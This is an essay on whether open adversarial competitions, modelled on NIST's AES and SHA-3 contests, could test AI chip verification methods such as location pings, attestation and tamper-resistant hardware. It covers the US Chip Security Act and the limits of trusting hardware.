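# Open Adversarial Competitions as a Test of AI Compute Verification

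## What AI compute verification is and how it can be tested by attack

AI compute verification means checking claims about AI computing, such as where the chips are, what they run and how much work they do, without relying on the owner's word. The *prover* owns or runs the chips and makes the claim, and the *verifier* wants it checked. For example, the prover might be a cloud company in Malaysia that bought American chips on condition that they stay there, with the US Department of Commerce as verifier. Or two governments might agree to limit the models they train and each verify the other's compliance. In both cases, the prover holds the hardware that produces much of the evidence, usually in a building the verifier cannot enter at will.

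A system that reports correctly for a hundred thousand cooperative owners may therefore still fail against one who wants a false report. Routine use will not reveal the weakness, so someone has to try to cheat the system. Cryptographers have long tested their designs this way in public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher behind much of today's encrypted traffic, and later the hash function SHA-3, by publishing rival designs and letting anyone attack them. Some argue that verification methods for AI chips should be tested the same way. Sceptics reply that chips differ from algorithms in ways that make this method unsuitable. Others would leave the attacks to appointed testers and accredited laboratories.

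### Three kinds of claim and the evidence for them

Claims about where chips are have had the most attention from lawmakers, and the main technical check on them is a timed signal, or ping. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the case of a chip that belongs in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the round trip. No signal outruns light, so a reply that arrives after a time *t* comes from a distance *d* of at most

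*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The real distance is normally a good deal shorter, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables take detours and routers add delay. Several servers give several circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap.

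The method is attractive because an owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, since the signal can't travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and that software alone could make it work on chips in the near future. Developers have since demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer.

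The response time indicates how far away the answer came from. To check that the right chip gave it, the verifier uses *attestation*, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it has loaded. In a typical scheme, the maker places a secret key in each chip at the factory and certifies the matching public key. When the machine starts, a small piece of fixed code computes a fingerprint of the software about to run. The verifier sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprint so that an old answer cannot be reused. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with those of known programs.

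Attestation is the basic evidence for claims about what chips run. It often comes with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. A TEE can attest to what it runs.

To support a claim about how much computing took place, the prover offers a *usage report*, a record of what the chips computed, how much and when. Software on the host machine or the chip's own firmware can write this record. A verifier who does not want to rely on either can put *network monitors* on the cables between machines. Machines training one large model together must exchange large volumes of updates at regular intervals, and this pattern is visible in the volume and timing of the traffic even if nobody reads its content.

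The prover has physical access to all of this equipment, so verifiers also want physical protection. *Tamper evidence* means that interference leaves a sign an inspector can find, as with a sealed box around a monitor. *Tamper resistance* means that interference is hard, or makes the device erase its secrets or stop working. A *side channel* leaks information through timing, power use, memory traffic or another physical effect of computing. A verifier might use a cluster's power draw as a clue to its workload, but an attacker might use leakage to recover the key that signs the attestations.

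### One claim, from chip to verifier

Suppose a prover with a cluster of 1,000 chips claims that the cluster ran only inference this month. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions, whereas training makes or alters a model. Under an agreement that capped training, a verifier would want to check a claim like this.

Attestations can confirm that 1,000 known chips are present and answering, but they can't reveal an extra rack next door that was never listed. To find that rack, the verifier has to rely on the chipmaker's sales records or a physical count. A count alone can also be fooled. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British think tank BISI, describes owners who pass audits by showing inspectors non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Counting and attestation make up for each other's weaknesses. During a count, an inspector can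 pick a machine and demand a signed answer on the spot, which a non-functional replica could not give.

A signed answer is reliable evidence only if the key exists nowhere outside the chip. The verifier must trust the manufacturer to have generated the keys properly, kept no copies and certified only real chips. It must also rely on the chip to protect its key from an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time, but researchers have published working attacks on the TEEs of several manufacturers.

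The software fingerprint identifies the program that the machine loaded at the start. To establish that this program can only do inference, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the fingerprinted file. A flexible program that accepts new instructions while it runs would also have a valid fingerprint, but the verifier would learn little from it about what the machine computes.

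The verifier must also check the period the claim covers, "this month". A thousand chips running for 30 days make 720,000 chip-hours, and the usage report has to account for all of them, including the hours when machines were restarting, idle or out for repair. If 2 per cent of the time is missing, that is 14,400 chip-hours, equivalent to the whole cluster running for more than half a day. The verifier must trust the counters that measured the work, the clock that dated it, and whatever stops the prover from deleting unfavourable records. It also needs a rule for gaps, fixed beforehand, because treating every gap as a violation would cause many false alarms, while excusing them all would let the prover hide violations in them.

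"Only inference" may be the hardest part to verify, because it is partly a matter of definition. Much current training consists of having a model produce many answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model towards the better ones, so a large share of the computing is inference. A cluster could also spend the month writing training text for a model that someone else trains in another country, and the prover's claim would be literally true. Better hardware doesn't solve this problem. The parties have to define "only inference", and the verifier has to trust its own method of sorting the recorded work into the agreed categories.

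Network monitors provide a check on the usage report from outside the chips. The verifier has to trust that the monitors cover every cable, that their makers built them honestly, and that training traffic still differs enough from inference traffic to tell them apart. That difference has shrunk as companies spread single models over many machines to serve users. The verifier also relies on an inspector to visit, examine the seals on the monitors closely, and tell a broken seal from a worn one. Finally, the reports go to a server, where software raises alarms and a person decides how to respond. Whoever operates that server can lose or alter a result more easily than any attacker in the data centre.

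The prover also faces a risk, because its models and its customers' data pass through the machines under inspection, and a monitor that copied everything could be used for espionage. This rules out the simplest solution, which is to record everything and examine it later.

Some failures in this chain can defeat verification on their own, and others cannot. If the list of chips is incomplete, even excellent attestations from the listed chips do not help. But a forged usage report still has to match the data from the network monitors, so a cheater may need to defeat both at once. Breaking a single component is therefore different from getting a false claim past the verifier, and test organizers have to decide which of the two to ask for.

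### Why it matters in 2026

The immediate use is enforcing export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought smuggling was still fairly small but expected it to grow, and Epoch AI, a research group, says it appears to have done so. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with a researcher in the field, includes one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The error bars are wide because indictments and press investigations have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to use statistical models to guess how many others went undetected.

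Nvidia, whose chips are at the centre of the dispute, said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (firms whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date. Coverage of 100,000 processors would be good evidence that the software runs at scale, but little evidence of how well it works against an owner who wants to deceive it.

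The other use, which is further off and more demanding, is to support proposals to pace AI development by law or treaty. These proposals generally need a way to show that a company or country is not training a more powerful model than it admits. Knowing the chips' location is of limited help, since they may be where everyone expects them. The verifier needs claims about use and quantity, and the prover may be a state, with far more money and patience than a smuggler.

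### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would write location checks into US law. Its supporters introduced it in May 2025 and said that the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia may have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled the company's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Even if Foster's account is right, it addresses only the objection that tracking may be infeasible, not the objection that it is untested.

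The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that leaves the choice of method open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described layperson, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that leave the country, one that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", so far as practicable. The options include audits at the buyer's site and pings. Newsroom America also lists company attestations, which here means declarations by a firm, not signatures from a chip. Rehman objects that the text asks for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. That seems a fair reading, although the Commerce Department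 could presumably demand more when it writes the rules.

The bill is close to passage but is not yet law. The committee approved it on 26 March, clearing it for a vote of the full House. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to fold it and two other export-control measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke on 12 November of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills. His was the last approval outstanding, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).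 Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also relays news of his support. As of 4 December Congress had not yet released the defence package or voted on it.

### CSET's assessment of the methods

If the Act passes, the Commerce Department will have to decide which methods count as "reliable". *Tracking AI Chips* attempts to answer that question in detail. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published it in September 2026 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. Their criteria are that a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects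 to, and pings.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Video, for example, is cheap and an inspector can repeat it as often as needed, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

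To compare the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up its leads, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had suggested a similar combination, and noted that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse and have not yet been switched on.

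The result holds across so many scenarios that it is robust to changes in the assumptions the researchers varied, but it still comes from a model. If smugglers learned to defeat pings cheaply, the number of chips found per dollar would fall sharply, and only attacks on a working system can show how likely that is. CSET acknowledges that location checks have "significant shortcomings", which it thinks have had too little attention. It expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise called the size of any deterrent effect unknowable. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the checks' precision at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from inland China but not to distinguish neighboring warehouses.

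Two of CSET's recommendations bear on testing. CSET recommends that regulators at first let each company use the method it prefers, so that industry can develop and evaluate the options. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, could later require the best of them. CSET also recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The initial trial period would be a natural time to test what a determined cheater can do.

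### Four ways of testing by attack

A test by attack needs a stated target. A *break* is a demonstrated failure of a property that a design's developers claim it has, so a design can be broken only if its developers make definite claims about it. For the cluster above, one target might be to make the verifier accept a usage report that describes a training run as inference. A narrower target would be to extract the signing key from a single chip. The test also needs a *referee*, the body that sets the rules, judges the breaks and announces the result.

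Four testing arrangements are in common use. An *open competition* is a public call for designs that anyone may attack, with a referee eliminating designs in published rounds. A *bounty* rewards anyone who demonstrates a stated kind of break in a fixed target. An *appointed red team* is a chosen group given access and payment to attack a system under agreed terms. *Certification* is testing by an accredited laboratory against a written standard. The table gives the usual form of each, though practice varies.

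| | Who may attack | What attackers get | Who judges | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Anyone, including rival designers | The full designs; for hardware, samples as well | The referee that issued the call | Designs, attacks and the reasons for each elimination |
| Bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules, sometimes by invitation | A fixed target, often without internal documents | The sponsor, often the maker | The terms of the reward; details of a break after repair, if at all |
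| Appointed red team | The chosen group | Whatever the contract allows, which may include source code, hardware and staff time | The client, on the team's findings | What the client agrees to release |
| Certification | The accredited laboratory | The product and the documents that the standard requires | The laboratory, and a body that issues the certificate | The certificate and its scope; seldom the failures |

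The columns show that arrangements admitting the most attackers tend to give each of them the least access, unless the system under test can be published online for free, as a cipher can. An AI server costs far more to distribute, and its maker will be reluctant to publish the chip's internal design. A red team can get both under contract, but outsiders then have to trust the client's account of what the team found, and verification is meant to remove the need for such trust.

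As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an open competition for AI compute verification like the one that selected AES. No government, standards body or company appears to have publicly invited rival designs and eliminated them through published rounds of attack, whether for location checks, attestation or usage reports.

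## The case for open competition: how AES and SHA-3 were chosen

The argument for such a competition rests mainly on two that NIST ran for cryptography, and on how the alternatives had fared before them. Bernstein (2024), a cryptographer who has organised a competition himself, writes in *Cryptographic Competitions* that competitions are "widely viewed as the safest way to select cryptographic algorithms". The US government came to the same view only after spending twenty years trying to get people to trust ciphers it had picked on its own.

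### The distrust that DES left behind

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's cipher in 1977. IBM designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose job includes breaking other people's ciphers. The algorithm was public, but IBM and the NSA kept secret the reasons for parts of its design, especially the tables of numbers at its core. Outsiders suspected that the numbers had been chosen to leave a hidden weakness. In 1994, one of the IBM designers explained that the tables protected the cipher against a type of attack that academics had not yet discovered in 1977. The NSA had a motive to keep the reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack, but the secrecy left DES under suspicion for seventeen years.

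DES also had a short key of 56 bits, which allows 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Each further bit doubles the work of trying them all. A government workshop in 1977 concluded that 48 bits would be unacceptable, 56 acceptable and 64 better, but the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman disputed the choice for years. Smid (2021), who led the AES work at NIST, recalls in the history *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that the concern never went away. Later key searches supported the critics. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days, and the following year a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours.

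The government's next attempt, announced in April 1993, made matters worse. SKIPJACK was a classified cipher that users could have only inside a tamper-resistant device, the Clipper Chip. The chip came with key escrow, which let officials with a court order recover the key to an intercepted message. Clipper is the example in this history most similar to AI compute verification, because it was a sealed chip in the user's hands that was supposed to work for the authorities even against the user's wishes.

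Since outsiders could not examine SKIPJACK, the government asked five experts to review it. They reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few people changed their minds. The experts seem to have been right, since cryptographers considered SKIPJACK a strong cipher for its 80-bit key when the government published it in 1998. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had found a flaw in the escrow protocol that let users encrypt messages without giving the government access. The panel had been asked to examine the cipher, and this flaw was outside it. Smid wonders whether a larger community would have caught the flaw at the design stage.

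The Clipper review gives advocates of open competition considerable support. An appointed panel reached a correct conclusion but convinced almost nobody, and its brief was too narrow to cover the part that failed. Still, Clipper is an imperfect test of how to review a design, because even a flawless review would probably not have saved it. Many people objected to key escrow itself, and companies expected foreign customers to refuse any product that contained it.

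### AES, from the 1997 call to the 2001 standard

NIST started again in January 1997 by publishing draft requirements for a new cipher and inviting comments. In April, 73 people came to a workshop at its campus in Maryland, where they settled on mandatory key sizes of 128 and 256 bits. Smid considers this a very significant result because this time the government had not picked the key size. Few of them were academics, so NIST held its later meetings alongside conferences that cryptographers already attended.

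The formal call followed on 12 September 1997. According to NIST's *AES Development*, a page of official documents on the process, candidates had to be unclassified, public and royalty-free worldwide. They had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Each entrant had to supply a complete specification, source code and an analysis of the cipher's resistance to known attacks. NIST said it would weigh security first, then cost (licensing, speed and memory), then characteristics such as flexibility and simplicity of design.

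NIST had no money to pay outsiders for research. It could offer the winners an honour and the attackers something to publish, but Smid's team was unsure that this would be enough. By the deadline in June 1998, NIST had received 21 submissions, six of them incomplete. The other 15 ciphers came from twelve countries, and *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2014) counts 50 cryptographers behind them. Two hundred people attended the first conference, in California that August, where the designers presented their ciphers and audience members proposed attacks on the spot.

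The first public review lasted about eight months and produced 28 papers and 56 sets of comments. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker et al., 1999) lists major attacks on five candidates: DEAL, FROG, HPC, LOKI97 and MAGENTA. Such attacks are usually impractical. The attack on LOKI97, for example, needed about 2⁵⁶ blocks of text and their encryptions, far more than an eavesdropper could collect. It still counted as a break because no attack on a good cipher should take less work than trying every key. NIST checked the results on LOKI97 and MAGENTA itself and confirmed the weakness in HPC by statistical testing. The five were also among the slowest candidates, which made them easy to drop.

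At the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, NIST gave attendees a form to vote on which candidates should go forward. Rijndael, a Belgian design, got 77 votes in favour and one against, while LOKI97 got one in favour and 86 against. NIST treated the poll as unofficial, but the top five ciphers (Rijndael, RC6, Twofish, MARS and Serpent) were the finalists it announced in August. The bottom five were the ones with major attacks against them. So people who had read the same papers as NIST reached much the same conclusions.

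The finalists then faced another nine months of attack. NIST received 37 papers for the third conference, held in New York in April 2000 with 230 participants, and 136 further sets of comments. Nobody broke a full finalist. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, could report attacks only on simplified versions. All five ciphers scramble a block by repeating a similar step, a *round*, many times, and cryptanalysts usually begin with a version that has fewer rounds and work upwards. A rough measure of how far they have left to go is

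*security margin* = 1 − (rounds attacked / rounds specified)

The best attack on Rijndael with a 128-bit key reached 7 of its 10 rounds, leaving a margin of 30 per cent, and needed almost every possible block of text. The best attack on Serpent reached 9 of its 32 rounds, and only with the longest key, leaving a margin of 72 per cent. NIST looked at figures like these but refused to rank the finalists by them, because a simple design attracts more attacks in a limited time and so looks weaker than it is, while a complicated or novel one may look strong because few people have worked out how to attack it.

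NIST chose Rijndael on 2 October 2000. It wrote in its report that any of the five finalists could have served and that none was outstandingly better than the rest. Rijndael ran fast on nearly every kind of machine and needed little memory. NIST also thought it among the easiest to defend against attacks that exploit timing or power use, although timing attacks on AES software later proved a real problem. NIST released a draft standard for comment in February 2001 and published the final version on 26 November.

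By 2020, NIST's programme for checking products had validated more than 5,700 implementations of AES, compared with fewer than 700 of DES over about thirty years. Part of that gap comes from growth in the encryption market. In 2003 the US government approved AES for its own classified information, up to top secret with the longer keys, which is a better sign of trust. Two Belgians had designed the cipher, and the NSA had not entered a candidate.

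### SHA-3, from the 2007 call to Keccak

The second competition concerned hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures depend on them because a signer normally signs the fingerprint rather than the file. If an attacker can construct two files with the same fingerprint (a *collision*), a signature on one will also be valid for the other. In the mid-2000s, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published an attack that cast doubt on SHA-1, the government's standard hash function. NIST wanted a new function to use alongside SHA-2, the newer family it had already approved, and deliberately copied the AES procedure.

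| | AES | SHA-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft criteria for comment | January 1997 | January 2007 |
| Formal call | September 1997 | November 2007 |
| Submissions received | 21 (June 1998) | 64 (October 2008) |
| First-round candidates | 15 (August 1998) | 51 (December 2008) |
| Second-round candidates | the 5 finalists | 14 (July 2009) |
| Finalists | 5 (August 1999) | 5 (December 2010) |
| Winner | Rijndael (October 2000) | Keccak (October 2012) |
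| Published standard | November 2001 | August 2015 |

By Bernstein's count, about 200 cryptographers submitted designs for SHA-3, four times as many as for AES. The five finalists were BLAKE, Grøstl, JH, Keccak and Skein, and the public had about a year and a half to attack them. The *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012) found that no published attack came close to threatening any of them in practice. The best comparable attack on Keccak covered 5 of its 24 rounds, leaving a security margin of 79 per cent. Grøstl and JH had margins of about 40 per cent, and NIST would have found it difficult to choose either without seriously considering more rounds.

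Keccak was also clearly faster in hardware. NIST also chose it because its construction has almost nothing in common with SHA-2, so a future attack on one is less likely to work on the other. NIST admitted that cryptanalysts had studied Keccak in less depth than BLAKE, Grøstl or Skein, and understood its type of design less well. By the time the standard came out in 2015, critics had begun to dispute NIST's neutrality, but the reasons for the choice had been public for three years.

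### What produced the trust

Two competitions, run by the same agency along the same lines, are a small sample. Both had all the features that might explain their success, so nobody can say how much each feature contributed. However, each feature seems to have made a difference at particular moments.

SKIPJACK and AES both had expert reviewers, but any sceptic could repeat the review of AES because its full specification was public. At the 1997 workshop, some participants wanted to submit optimised software without publishing its code, and NIST decided against this for the sake of transparency. But publishing a design does not guarantee that all of it will be examined. NIST noted that the complexity of MARS may have hindered its analysis.

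Attackers also need a fixed target. NIST required every AES candidate to support the same block and key sizes, and allowed no changes during a round of the competition. At the New York conference, a panel of finalists' designers each named their favourite cipher apart from their own. Rijmen, one of Rijndael's two designers, chose RC6, and the other four chose Rijndael, on condition that it had at least 18 encryption rounds. NIST still kept Rijndael's number of rounds unchanged, partly because a change would have invalidated much of the performance data and left it unclear which security results still held. The equivalent for AI compute verification would be one agreed claim, such as the amount of computing a cluster did in a month, that every entrant has to support and every attacker tries to falsify.

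That panel also shows the value of rivals as reviewers. Each of those four designers stood to gain from a flaw in Rijndael, so their preference for it carries more weight than a hired reviewer's would. Rivals also did much of the security analysis in the SHA-3 competition, and NIST could hardly have hired a team with as much skill and as strong a motive. Chang and colleagues credit submitters, along with other cryptographers, for the analysis behind the decision. They also thank the organisers of the SHA-3 Zoo, a public website set up to support attacks on the candidates. Five of the six people they name were designers of BLAKE, Grøstl or Keccak.

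Smid's team at NIST feared from the start that a short competition would leave it with too little evidence to choose well, and that a long one would lose people's interest. AES took just over three years from the call to the choice of a winner, and SHA-3 took nearly five. The designers of Grøstl and Skein had to make substantial changes because of attacks on their first- and second-round versions. A single-round contest might have standardised one of them without those changes. Even a long contest doesn't guarantee that flaws will be found in time, since candidates in later competitions have been broken very late.

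NIST published its reasons each time it narrowed the field, along with all the papers and comments it had received. For AES, it decided against giving the finalists numerical scores, which would have looked more objective, because people disagreed about how much each criterion should count and weights set by NIST alone would have seemed unfair. NIST could never be certain that it would be able to keep giving its reasons. If the NSA had found a weakness and classified it, NIST would have had to drop a candidate without saying why. The two agencies discussed this problem and found no good solution, but luckily it never arose. It could easily arise in a competition for verification hardware, which intelligence agencies would want both to attack and to exploit.

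Finally, foreigners could enter and win. During the last round, NIST heard a rumour from Europe that MARS would win because IBM was American and had worked with the government on DES. The Belgian victory disproved this, and Smid says his team knew that a foreign winner would make the process more credible. The NSA's decision not to enter probably helped too, since an NSA victory would have made the contest look rigged. Export controls could have hindered foreign participation. At first, NIST could send the candidates' software abroad only to people who promised to use it personally, but programmers outside the United States then wrote their own versions. An American chip security competition open to Chinese engineers would face much stricter controls, and its hardware would be much harder to ship than software. But if the purpose is to verify an agreement between the two countries, a failure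 by Chinese engineers to break a design would matter most.

Much of the testimony about why people trusted AES comes from NIST and its former staff, who have reason to be proud of it. Bernstein, writing from outside NIST, also reports that researchers credit the competition with a tremendous increase in confidence in some block ciphers. Other standards bodies, including those for Wi-Fi and web encryption, adopted AES when they were free to choose something else.

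### The same reasoning applied to verification hardware

Some designers of verification hardware reason in much the same way. The most developed proposal is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a series of reports for the British research agency ARIA. An AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, the *guarantee processor*, and all data and instructions entering or leaving would pass through this second chip. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that, for example, training a model took less than a given amount of computing, without disclosing the actual figure. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key, and it could also be set to destroy the AI chip.

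Petrie and colleagues argue that rival states might accept an inspector who saw everything and reported only whether the rules had been kept, but are unlikely to agree on who that should be. The device is meant to take the inspector's place, so each side must be able to satisfy itself that the other has hidden nothing inside. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open source and auditable. They think an early international agreement might have to rely on existing products as a stopgap. To build more trust in those products, the makers would share the design documents and source code and go through every decision with experts from the other side. Reviewers would take sample devices apart to check that they matched the documents, and would investigate any choice that nobody could justify, which in the case of DES would have meant starting with its tables.

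Chipmakers guard their designs closely, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that only the guarantee processor has to be open. This processor can be much smaller, simpler and slower than the AI chip, and its maker could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result, so that no single maker could falsify it. NIST used similar reasoning when it chose a SHA-3 design unlike SHA-2, so that an attack on one would be unlikely to work on the other.

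The case for open competition is weaker for the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that hardware security commonly relies on obscurity, because attackers have more of an advantage there than in cryptography. They found four devices on sale with the highest rating for physical protection under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, but little public information about how any of them resists tampering. If secrecy does protect an enclosure, publishing its design would weaken that protection, a drawback that did not apply to AES.

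Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, two of the flexHEG authors, have proposed a programme to build such hardware in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The programme would last three years and cost around $30 million, which would pay for a working prototype and help the industry agree on standards. Companies would then take over. Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that companies would do this early work, because none has the right mix of skills and incentives. They insist on doing it in public because "building securely means building openly", and they expect outsiders to trust the design if they can test it. Independent researchers should be able to confirm that it contains no backdoor.

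Both proposals argue for openness and outside scrutiny, but neither calls for a competition. The IFP essay mentions "separate, competing teams" as one advantage of a programme in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Those teams would compete to build something, with the funder as judge. The essay does not ask them to break one another's designs, or propose eliminating designs because of published attacks. The flexHEG reports express hope for thorough red-teaming and suggest a certification process for the guarantee processor. They also propose a review by the other side's experts, which resembles an appointed red team with two clients. Both proposals would provide full specifications, and the flexHEG plan would also let foreigners examine them. Neither sets up rivals with a motive to attack, or a referee who publishes reasons for each elimination.

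An advocate of competition would have to add those, but could build on some existing work. Petrie and Aarne list 25 design requirements, from accurate timekeeping to resistance against physical attack, which could serve as a first draft of the criteria in a call for submissions. The guarantee processor is a promising target because it is small and meant to be public. The protocols for location pings, attestations and usage reports are documents and software, which an organiser could publish as easily as a cipher. Clipper's failure was in its protocol, and anyone could have looked for that kind of flaw by reading a specification.

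Time may be the bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. If a competition issued its call in January 2027 and followed the AES timetable, it would name a winner in early 2030. If the winning design had to be built into AI chips, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that those chips would take another four to eight years to replace older ones at the frontier. An organiser in a hurry would do better to start with the protocols, or with parts that owners can add to existing machines, such as the replacement network card that Petrie and Aarne favour.

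## The case against: a chip is not an algorithm

The cryptographers who attacked Rijndael in 1999 were testing the same cipher that people use today. Their results still apply because a published text describes the cipher completely and every correct copy gives the same output. Sceptics doubt that a verifier would learn much about other chips from three years of attacks on test units. Few outsiders can inspect the factory, and one unit may differ from the next. The owner, who is also the most likely attacker, keeps the chip for years. If someone finds a flaw in the circuits, nobody can send out a fix.

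Two 2026 papers from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, raise these doubts. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, lists what each side should treat as "always untrusted, even if inspected", including every information-processing chip that the party relying on it did not make and assemble in its own country. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a fellowship project that does not necessarily reflect MIRI's view, Gloria Z is more hopeful about trusted execution environments (TEEs) but thinks their biggest problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Both papers are about whether to trust chips, not how to run a contest, but if they are right, winning a contest would do little to show that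 a chip can be trusted.

### Software has a fingerprint, hardware does not

bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, a 2019 essay by the hardware engineer Andrew Huang, explains the difference through hash functions. An expert who has reviewed a program can publish its hash. Anyone who downloads the program can then hash their own copy just before running it, and a match means they have exactly what the expert reviewed. This is how people come to rely on the Linux kernel, with its 25 million lines of code, without reading it.

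Huang argues that there is no "hardware hash function". Even if a maker published every drawing for a billion-transistor processor, a buyer could not confirm that a particular processor matched them without taking it apart layer by layer, which destroys it. Factory staff, couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers also handle a chip before it reaches the buyer, and any of them could alter or swap it. Huang had built an open-source laptop and worked in the chip business, where he had edited the masks (the stencils that print the circuits) of finished designs. He concluded that open hardware deserves exactly as much trust as closed hardware, because he saw no inherent reason to trust either.

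Suppose a contest sends 50 sample chips to attackers and nobody breaks them. The verifier then has to rely on 100,000 chips with the same part number in another country. The contest is evidence about those chips only if the factory built them to the same design, and the contest can't show that it did.

AES had a milder form of this problem. The cipher has to run in a particular program or on a particular chip, and NIST left the checking of those products to a separate programme. A verification contest could also judge only the design, but then somebody else would have to check the chips.

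### What a microscope can find

Most companies that design chips send the drawings to another company's factory. To check that the factory followed them, an inspector can strip a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the drawings. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tried this on four chips of different generations. They could not alter finished chips, so one of them made 40 small changes to the drawings and the others looked for mismatches without knowing what had been changed or where. They found 37 of the 40, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million components, according to innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Nvidia's H100 is made with a process that its manufacturer labels 4-nanometre.

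It was unclear whether better microscopes would have caught the other three. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images and concluded that much of the problem lies in the *cell library*, the catalogue of small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. All four libraries contained cells that do different things but look the same, or nearly so, in the images. Most often, one cell was the logical opposite of the other. In a case study on an open-source processor, the researchers showed that swapping such cells could create a backdoor that this kind of inspection would miss. They also found a simple remedy, which is to tell the design software not to use the lookalikes. A competition organiser could easily make this a condition of entry.

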